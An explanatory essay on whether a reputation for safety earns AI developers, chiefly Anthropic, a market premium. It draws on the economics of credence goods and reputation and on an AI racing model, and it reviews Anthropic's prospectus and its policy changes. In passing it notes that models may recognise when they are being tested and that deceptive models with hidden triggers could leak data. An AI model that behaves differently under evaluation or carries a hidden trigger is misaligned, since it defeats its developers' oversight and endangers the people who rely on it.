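# Safety reputation as a market advantage for cautious AI developers

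## What a safety reputation is and how it could earn money

An AI company's safety reputation is what outsiders believe, rightly or wrongly, about how careful it is. Customers, governments, insurers, investors and job applicants all form these beliefs and may act on them, for instance by signing a contract, charging less for cover or accepting a job. A developer's trust premium is the extra income it earns because people believe it is careful, whether through higher prices, more customers or lower costs.

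The subject matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Suppose one of them has finished a model. It can release the model today or spend two more months testing whether the model leaks customers' data, ignores instructions or helps an amateur build a weapon. The tests use staff time and computing power. They also impose a cost of delay, which is the income the developer loses by releasing the model later, and a rival may sign up customers it would have won in those two months. Some developers say this kind of care wins enough business to pay for itself. Others say buyers pay for capability and early release. A third view is that care pays for itself only where outsiders can check it.

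### How the developers present themselves

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has made safety the centre of its public identity. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Dubach (2026) writes in *Two Anthropics*, an essay on his personal blog, that they believed powerful AI would arrive with or without them, so a safety-minded company had to stay at the frontier, where rivals would see its practices succeed and adopt them. Anthropic calls this the race to the top, in which rivals copy a careful firm's safety practices because those practices bring it business. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind speaks of building AI responsibly. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has argued that models anyone can download are safer because many people can scrutinise them. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has said that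 the safest AI is one that seeks the truth, though Dubach counts xAI among Anthropic's less constrained competitors.

Several of these companies also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Dubach notes that the three share structural features, but says similar regulatory pressure could explain this just as well as copying.

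### Product safety, catastrophic-risk safety and limits on use

Product safety means protecting the customer who uses the model, for example from errors, data leaks or embarrassing output. A bank that offers its account holders a chatbot has an obvious reason to pay for that protection, much as Volvo's buyers had reason to pay for a car that protected the people inside.

Catastrophic-risk safety protects the public from severe harm, most of which would fall on people who are not the developer's customers. If a model helps someone spread a disease, a bank that uses the model is only one victim among millions. Even if a customer knew how much a month of weapons-risk testing had reduced that danger, they would have little selfish reason to pay for the testing. Any reward has to come from those with other reasons to value this safety: a government responsible for the public, an insurer that would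 have to pay the claims, researchers who prefer a careful employer, or customers who guess that a company careful about catastrophes will also be careful with their data.

A developer can also limit what paying customers may do with its model, which makes the product worth less to the customers affected. Anthropic's terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dubach recounts that when the department sought to renegotiate those terms, Anthropic refused, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Customers can read such limits in the contract before signing, but no one can check the quality of a developer's testing that way.

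People use the word "safety" for all of this, so evidence about one meaning is easily misapplied to another. For example, a survey in which companies rank data protection as their top concern supports a trust premium for product safety, but gives very little reason to think the same companies would pay for two months of weapons tests.

### Why buyers cannot judge safety for themselves

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, and learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni added a third category, the credence good, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists have since used the term in two senses. It can mean a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what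 the buyer needs, as a doctor does. It can also mean a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, and this is the sense that matters for AI safety.

Product safety falls between an experience good, such as wine, and a credence good. A customer who uses a model daily will notice its errors and may hear of a data leak, though perhaps not of every leak. Catastrophic-risk safety is close to a pure credence good, because severe accidents are so rare that going without one is almost no evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a severe accident, and a careless one has ten times that risk, or 1 in 100. An observer who starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless then sees it go five years without an accident. A careful developer would do so 99.5% of the time and a careless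 one 95.1% of the time, so the observer's confidence that the developer is careful should rise only from 50% to about 51%.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways a mechanic can exploit such ignorance: doing too little work, doing too much, and billing for work he never did. Customers are often told to ask for the replaced part to guard against the last of these. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. In the paper's model, prices can keep experts honest only under certain conditions. One is that either the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided or the law makes the expert liable for providing too little. A customer who reads that an AI developer "tested extensively" has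 nothing like the replaced part to check the claim against.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines how this affects a whole market, using the example of used cars. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. In the paper's model, the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both would gain from the sale of any car. But buyers cannot see x. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2, or three quarters of the price. Buyers would therefore overpay at every price at which owners would sell, so nobody trades. With other numbers, only the best cars leave the market and the rest still sell.

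Unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI developers choose how careful to be, but his reasoning still applies. If customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will pay both for average care. The careful developer bears the whole cost of its two months and earns back only a small part of it because, as Akerlof observes, the returns to good quality then go mainly to the group of sellers and not to the one who supplied it. Customers' inability to tell the difference also lets developers engage in safety-washing, which is presenting ordinary or empty practices as safety work to gain trust.

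Researchers have begun to study lemons among AI systems directly. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a simulated market in which people chose whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality, with varying amounts of disclosure about each system. Some of the bad systems could still show high accuracy in outside tests. According to the paper, even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if a low-accuracy label reliably identifies the bad systems. In that study, quality meant how well a system helped with a decision, which users can at least partly discover. A badge for catastrophic-risk safety would have to certify something that users do not observe and that, in most years, nobody else observes either.

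Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A guarantee from an AI developer against a catastrophe would be worth little, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying from the company.

### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which makes honesty harder to sustain. They also assumed that customers freely tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

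Even so, every firm cheats at the ordinary competitive price. Competition has pushed that price down to the cost of making the high-quality product, so a firm earns no profit from future sales and gives up nothing by losing them. Customers who understand this will refuse to pay for high quality. A price above cost solves the problem by giving the firm future profit to lose. The firm then keeps its promise as long as that profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call the extra payment "protection money". It works like a bond, a sum that someone deposits and forfeits if they break their word.

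A price above cost should attract new firms until the profit disappears. In their account, the profit disappears through spending rather than price cuts. Firms compete by investing in things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising, a logo or a shop fitted out for one brand, and the premium becomes the normal return on that investment. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result. A newcomer without a reputation must at first sell good products at the price of poor ones, and the later premium repays that early loss. A developer may therefore earn a real trust premium and still be no richer over its whole life than a firm that never sought one.

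In this theory, customers who cannot see a firm's costs may also take its conspicuous sunk spending as a sign of how much it stands to lose. Dubach reads one episode at Anthropic in a similar way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the top job at OpenAI or a merger of the two companies, and he declined both. Dubach considers this the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to signal credibility. The refusal is decent evidence about his motives at that time, but it is weaker as a bond because the sacrifice was already complete. It restrains Anthropic today only to the extent that breaking a promise would destroy something the company still has.

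### How large the reward must be

A short calculation shows how much profit a reputation must bring in before it keeps a firm honest. It needs four quantities:

- π is the yearly profit from the reputation after paying for safety.
- c is the yearly saving from quietly cutting safety.
- q is the yearly chance of being found out.
- δ is the weight the firm gives to next year's income, so that δ = 0.9 means it values a dollar next year at 90 cents now.

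If outsiders find the firm out, it loses π for good.

Consider a firm that cheats for one year. It still collects π, and it pockets c as well. With chance q outsiders discover the cheating by the end of the year, and every later π is gone. Seen from today, those later profits are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, a sum that comes to δπ/(1−δ). The expected loss is q times that amount, and honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

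qδπ/(1−δ) ≥ c

Rearranging gives the condition on the reputation's yearly profit:

**π ≥ c(1−δ)/(δq)**

The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it. Its expected income W satisfies W = π + c + δ(1−q)W, and honest income, π/(1−δ), is at least as large as W exactly when the same inequality holds.

The condition has the same form as one in an earlier version of Shapiro's model, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). There Shapiro shows that the price of a good product must exceed its cost by at least r times the saving from making the poorest version, where r is the interest rate per period. Setting r equal to (1−δ)/δ gives the condition above for a firm that is certain to be caught. Shapiro then allows for qualities that buyers may not notice even after purchase, such as his example of "safety features", by dividing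 r by the chance that they do notice.

In the cases below, c is 5% of revenue. All the numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any company. Revenue here means income over a full year, but developers often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Yearly chance of being found out (q) | Profit the reputation must yield (π) | Trust premium needed if c is the whole cost of safety |
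|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1% of revenue | 6.1% of revenue |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 11.1% of revenue | 16.1% of revenue |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.7% of revenue | 11.7% of revenue |

The last column follows from defining π as profit after paying for safety. If cheating saves the entire safety budget, the trust premium has to cover both the 5% budget and π. A developer whose reputation earns exactly what its safety work costs breaks even on being careful, but it would still gain by dropping the work while keeping the reputation.

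If the chance of discovery falls from one in two to one in twenty, the profit needed to keep a developer honest rises tenfold. Outsiders will usually notice a leak of customer data sooner than a skipped weapons test, so a modest reward could keep a developer honest about product safety but have no effect on catastrophic-risk safety. Shapiro finds that if buyers learn the truth only after n years, the required premium grows roughly n-fold when the interest rate is low. According to *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982), such lags are why reputation protects quality only imperfectly.

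The third case differs from the first only in the firm's patience. A developer might give little weight to next year's profits because it is short of money or expects the contest among AI companies to end soon. In the extreme case, which Klein and Leffler describe, everybody knows the date of the firm's last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale whatever the premium, and customers, foreseeing this, will pay only for poor quality. The firm then has no reason to keep quality up on the sale before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, so no premium works at all. Uncertainty about the date is enough to prevent this. A firm that expects its sales to grow, by contrast, has more future profit at risk and needs a smaller premium today.

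Some of the simplifications make reputation look more effective than it is. A real firm seldom loses π permanently, because customers forgive it or find switching too much trouble. Klein and Leffler add that forgetful customers and a steady inflow of ignorant new ones both raise the required premium. Other simplifications make reputation look less effective than it is. Managers may care about keeping their word or about the public, and would then do the work for a smaller premium. A legal minimum standard can also help. In Shapiro's model, raising the minimum reduces c, the amount a firm saves by cheating, and so lowers the required premium.

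The condition also depends on customers blaming the right company. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and the firm at fault bears only its share of the loss. An accident that turned the public against AI in general would therefore hurt careful developers too.

### Trust premium against cost of delay

The developer with the finished model therefore weighs a trust premium against the cost of the two months, which consists of the bill for the tests and the income lost to delay. The lost income counts twice. It lowers π, because a careful firm gives it up, and it raises c, because a firm that quietly skips the tests can release early and keep it. Together, these effects mean that each dollar of delay requires 1 + (1−δ)/(δq) dollars of trust premium. That is $1.22 in the first of the three cases, $3.22 in the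 second, where outsiders have only a one in twenty chance of noticing, and $2.33 in the third.

The cost of a two-month delay depends on how long the model would sell. Suppose a new model would bring in a steady extra income for twelve months, until its successor replaces it on a fixed date. If it is released two months late, the developer has to earn 20% more in each of the remaining ten months to make up the lost income. If the model would have sold for three years, the figure is about 6%. Both figures would be higher if customers went to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

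The trust premium is harder to measure. It builds up over years and comes from separate parties, perhaps as a slightly higher price from one customer and a lower salary demand from a researcher who had other offers. A developer can estimate two months of lost sales from its own records, but to estimate the premium it would have to know what the same customers, insurers and recruits would have done if they had thought it careless.

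## The case that careful developers win customers

People who believe that careful developers win customers think much safety research also improves the product, so a developer would want to do a good deal of it even if nobody outside the company noticed. Anthropic has argued this since 2023, and it adds that rivals will copy careful practices once those practices attract customers.

### Anthropic's argument since 2023

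The earliest full statement of this case is Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which the company sorts its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether those methods really work and looks for ways they fail.

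Anthropic wrote that methods for training safer models are often "economically valuable". One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. A model trained this way follows instructions better, which customers will pay for, and refuses harmful requests more often. Safety researchers had argued over whether such a profitable technique counted as safety research, and Anthropic said it did.

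In the earlier calculation, c was the yearly saving from quietly cutting safety. For work of this sort c is small and may be negative, because a firm that dropped the work would save some staff time and computing power but have a worse product to sell. The firm therefore has little reason to cut the work, even without a reputation to protect. This argument applies to much less of alignment science. Testing whether a model is hiding its intentions does not visibly improve the product for customers unless the test finds a fault, and the fault may be a reason not to release the model. Anthropic allowed for this in the essay, writing that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, its role would be to supply the evidence for halting development. The company would then have nothing new to sell.

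In the essay, Anthropic makes the race-to-the-top argument only tentatively, writing that showing that alignment research makes models more valuable "may also be useful for incentivizing AI developers" to invest more in safety. In *Anthropic*, a page of public notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never explains why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

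Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. For example, a shop that lets a model handle refunds wants it to follow the refund policy and do nothing else. A model that reliably stays within its instructions is also less likely to break into someone's computer system in pursuit of a goal. TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a conversation among the company's co-founders, adds that customers dislike models that hallucinate (present invented facts as true) or are easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). If Anthropic fixes these faults, its rivals have to match it or lose business.

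The commercial argument for building controllable models is a good one, but it applies just as well to OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Even a developer with no interest in preventing catastrophes would have the same commercial reason to stop its models from inventing facts. OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity and Google DeepMind's talk of responsibility are statements of duty that don't depend on safety winning customers.

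In November 2026, the month Anthropic's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, said at the Nasdaq exchange that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic wanted to prove that a careful developer can do well in business, and to get its rivals to compete over safety. The first aim is easier to meet. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, so a company with a reputation for caution can clearly sell AI. But those customers could all have come for Claude's skill at writing software, without considering caution.

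### How caution could bring in business

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales document from the time of its Claude 3.5 models, makes the case to business buyers. Its most direct promise is "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". One of its examples is DoorDash, a food-delivery company that built an automated contact centre with Claude in eight weeks. Anthropic says Claude's ability to limit hallucinations, detect abusive language and resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) helped DoorDash halve the development time. GitLab, which makes software for storing and writing code, said Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors", and also praised its accuracy.

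All of these are rewards for product safety. Resistance to jailbreaks overlaps most with catastrophic-risk safety, since the safeguard that stops a prankster from making a bank's chatbot swear may also stop someone from getting help with a weapon. The overlap is only partial, because a bank would be satisfied with a chatbot that resists ordinary customers, while a weapons safeguard has to resist a determined expert. In the same document, Anthropic also presents its research on deceptive models as protection for the buyer, warning that a model with a hidden trigger could leak a company's data. A buyer might reasonably value that research, but no customer in the document says they bought because of it.

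Caution can also help a developer win over a customer's legal and compliance departments. Before a large company uses a model, its staff may ask how the developer handles data, what it tests and who is responsible when something goes wrong. An executive at nCino, which sells software to banks, says in the sales document that the supplier's "trust and security policy" was among the first things his company asked about, and that Anthropic seemed ahead of its competitors. He also said the model's performance had "blown our minds".

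Faster approval by customers could offset some of what a developer loses by releasing late. Suppose a bank's lawyers begin their review on the day of release and take six months over most developers' models, but only four over a model from a developer they trust. The trusted developer could release two months after its competitors and still start earning from that bank on the same day they do. This advantage comes from a reputation for safety, whether or not it is deserved. The lawyers mainly care about product safety, but if they take a developer's catastrophic-risk policy as a sign that it is careful in general, that policy has commercial value too. The nCino executive's remark is some evidence that buyers reason this way. However, it and the comments from the other two companies are testimonials that the seller chose to publish, and none of the three companies says what it would have done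 if Anthropic had been equally capable but less careful.

New laws could also favour a careful developer. A company that already tests for dangerous capabilities and publishes its methods has little to change when a law requires both, while its rivals have to catch up. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic endorsed it after opposing SB 1047, a much stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Because such laws concern severe public harm, they can make work on catastrophic risk commercially worthwhile even when customers would not reward it, though only up to the level the law requires. Dubach thinks Anthropic's safety position will keep its commercial value only if the European Union enforces its AI Act firmly and the United States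 gives practices like Anthropic's legal backing. He found that, as of May 2026, the United States had no such federal framework.

Finally, caution might open sectors where mistakes are especially serious, such as medicine, insurance and defence. Dubach names the drug makers Pfizer and Novo Nordisk and the insurer AIG among Anthropic's customers, but he also says that contracts like these came down to a "procurement bake-off", a direct comparison of competing products. Caution could have mattered in those comparisons, but this doesn't show that it did. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for cybersecurity work, because of what the model could do. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* cites this as a case of safety commitments shaping what the company sells. The restriction protected the public. It also gave the chosen organisations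 a selfish reason to want the model, since others could not get it, but Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else.

The evidence from defence is worse for the argument. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a critical essay on LessWrong, says that Claude Opus 4.6 was at one point the only model cleared for classified military use. It quotes the Pentagon as saying that it was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed the company, which suggests that capability kept the talks going. Anthropic then lost government business because of its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

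### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus describes a company to people who may buy its shares, and the company can be liable if it misleads them. Reuters journalists Wang and Soni reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, before Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October. In the draft, Anthropic called building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems" a "collective responsibility" and said it believed "that the market will reward it".

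Anthropic's claim in that sentence is weaker than it may seem. Customers can want reliability and security for selfish reasons, so the market could reward both without rewarding safety from catastrophic risks. Anthropic also did not claim there that the reward would go to the most careful developer. If the responsibility is collective, the reward may be too, and careless developers would share in it as they would in Akerlof's market.

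Wang and Soni report that elsewhere in the draft, Anthropic said the returns on its safety investments are unclear. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between that work, computing power and expensive staff. It gave no figure for its spending on safety research, though it had said earlier in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Companies list possible disappointments in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the admission is only weak evidence that safety work brings no financial return. Still, Anthropic was unwilling to promise investors a return that its sales staff had promised customers in some detail.

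Anthropic also told investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which it described as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Unlike the seller of an ordinary credence good, then, Anthropic shares some of its buyers' uncertainty about the product's quality.

Lansing quotes the public filing as warning that any safety controversy or incident could significantly damage the business, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency". Under the theory of reputation as a bond, the threat of such a loss should keep a firm careful. But a firm gains less from behaving well if it may lose its reputation even when it has done nothing wrong.

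The earlier formula can take account of this. Let p be the yearly chance that a careful firm loses its reputation anyway, and let q now be the whole yearly chance that a careless firm loses it, for whatever reason. Careful conduct only lowers the chance of loss from q to p, and the profit from the reputation must satisfy

**π ≥ c(1 − δ(1−p)) / (δ(q−p))**

With δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and c at 5% of revenue, a reputation must bring in profit equal to 1.1% of revenue to make care worthwhile if careful firms are never blamed. If they have a one in ten chance each year of losing their reputation through no fault of their own, the figure rises to 2.6%. If customers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones after an accident, so that p equals q, no profit is large enough.

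Anthropic disclosed other ways in which caution could cost it money. It said regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors, and that rules it supports could slow its growth relative to those competitors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) opens by explaining that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, which suggests that safety is not always profitable.

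Dario Amodei has not claimed that caution is always profitable. In October 2026 he answered Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic, with a list of the company's safety decisions, which included delaying Mythos, filtering biological requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post on the exchange, thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost. The most defensible version of the argument is therefore that some careful decisions lose money, but together they build a reputation that earns it back from customers who value being able to trust the company.

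That version is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position on slowing down. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" by limiting how fast the most capable models advance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company confident that customers would reward its caution should worry less about slowing down first. Anthropic's position makes sense if customers pay for controllable models but not for slower progress, as the distinction between product safety and catastrophic-risk safety would suggest.

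### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, believes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the company's later retreat.

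Dubach's reply, that similar regulatory pressure could have produced similar documents, is also plausible. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Both explanations could be true, since governments may have created the demand for a document while Anthropic supplied the model for it. But neither explanation involves customers. Evidence of a race to the top would have to be something like a developer that adopted a framework after losing contracts because it lacked one, which the order of publication cannot show.

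Rivals also seem to have copied only some parts of Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic has solved alignment* argues that the policy was meant to get competitors to make similar commitments, and that they never did. This fits with GovAI's view if other companies copied the policy's form, including its tests and capability thresholds, but not a firm promise to stop alone. A careless developer can write a framework much more easily than it can promise to stop, because stopping could cost it months of sales.

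In version 3 of its safety policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company had the binding commitment when it was worth $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion. The company's defenders answer that a promise nobody would keep is worse than an honest limit. GovAI largely agreed, but warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might now copy this change too.

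Even a successful race to the top would eventually eliminate the trust premium of the company that started it, because customers have no reason to pay one developer extra for a practice that every rival has matched. Anthropic could accept that outcome for the public's sake. To keep earning a premium, however, it would have to keep finding new practices that customers value, and each advantage would last only until rivals caught up.

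Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread between developers. He judged that capabilities were spreading faster by May 2026. That counts against the hope that developers will copy each other's safety practices quickly enough to make the industry safe in time. But it is a poor test of whether they copy them at all, because developers have strong reasons to match one another's capabilities whether or not Anthropic influences their safety work.

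## The case that markets pay for capability and speed

People who think markets pay for capability and speed accept that customers want a model that follows instructions and keeps data private, but doubt that customers will pay for work that mostly protects other people. They expect a developer that slows down for such work to lose business to one that doesn't. They also point to Anthropic, which in 2026 dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and asked the industry to slow down together.

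### Who benefits from catastrophic-risk safety

How much a customer will pay to reduce catastrophic risk depends on how much of the harm would fall on that customer. Suppose that testing a new model lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The tests are then worth $100 million to the world. If they cost the developer $20 million, including the cost of delay, the benefit is five times the cost. But suppose the developer has 10,000 customers, who together would suffer 1% of the harm. The tests are worth $1 million to the customers combined, or $100 each, so the developer could not recover its $20 million even if every customer paid the full $100.

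Each customer also has a reason to pay less than $100 for the tests. If the other 9,999 pay, the last one is just as safe without paying, and so is a company that buys from a careless competitor of the developer.

The protection is worth even less if other developers sell equally capable models without the tests, because an attacker can use one of those instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also starts from the fact that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers.

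If the law made developers compensate the people they harm, developers would have a reason to test even if no customer paid for testing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as supporting existing liability law but rejecting the view that liability alone could ensure safety, and agrees on both points. But liability, like a developer's guarantee, is limited by what the developer can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, the victims bear at least 90% of the loss.

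Customers might still reward weapons testing as a sign that a developer is careful in general. But the developer then needs to do only enough testing to impress them, which may be far less than the danger calls for.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

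A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

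The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the team gains εes/µ.
- It had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

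Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

**s = µ/(en)**

If that comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose complete safety, but five teams would choose s = 0.4 and so run a 60% risk of disaster.

The paper also covers two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the risk of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

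| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and so does a smaller µ. As µ approaches 0, teams take no precautions. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

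Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability makes the race in their model more dangerous, and that the race is always safest when teams have no such information. This result does not count against telling customers how safe an AI system is, because the model has no customers and nobody in it rewards safety.

The model exaggerates the pressure on real developers in some ways. It assumes a single winner, whereas several AI companies sell products at the same time and release new ones every few months. It also assumes all safety work slows a team down, although some, such as training AI systems on human feedback, improves the product for customers. The model fits best when a developer holds back a finished product to run tests that its customers will never notice.

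In another way, the model understates the pressure, because it assumes that a disaster wipes out the winner's whole gain. That gives every team a strong selfish reason to avoid one, whereas a real developer might lose much less than the strangers it harmed.

### Adding a reward for visible safety

The model can be extended to include a trust premium. This extension is only an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose customers pay more to a developer they can see is safe, and the developer spends the extra income on computing power and staff. It thereby wins back a fraction ρ of the speed it gave up for safety, and its score becomes

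**c − (1−ρ)s**

This is the original race when ρ is 0, and safety no longer slows a team down when ρ reaches 1. If ρ is below 1, a team that drops all its precautions still gains a lead of 1 − ρ over an equally capable team that takes every precaution. Safety would give a team an advantage in the race only if ρ were above 1.

But teams may choose complete safety before ρ reaches 1, because they also want to avoid a disaster. If they know nobody's capability, the same steps as before give s = µ/((1−ρ)en), so they choose complete safety once ρ is at least 1 − µ/(en), which is 0.6 for the five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. A reward of 0.3 would raise their safety from 0.4 to about 0.57 and lower the risk of disaster from 60% to 43%.

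These figures hold only if a disaster would hurt the developer as much as the model assumes. A developer that cared only about winning, because the harm would fall on strangers, would drop its precautions at any ρ below 1. The less of the harm a developer would bear, the closer the reward ρ must be to 1 for the developer to keep its precautions.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite

Those who doubt that caution pays can also cite what careful developers have done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

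The promise was always conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the policy's second version that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. They say Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. The promise to pause is gone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

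- It could not tell clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were acting slowly.
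- One company could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the head of Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

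Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Rivals are then too far behind to take many of its customers, and the promise lapses if the lead disappears, much as the strongest team in the racing model becomes less careful when its lead shrinks. Anthropic also promises a delay if all its competitors with highly capable models can make such a safety argument and it has yet to match them. Those competitors are paying for strong safeguards too, so matching them puts Anthropic at no special disadvantage.

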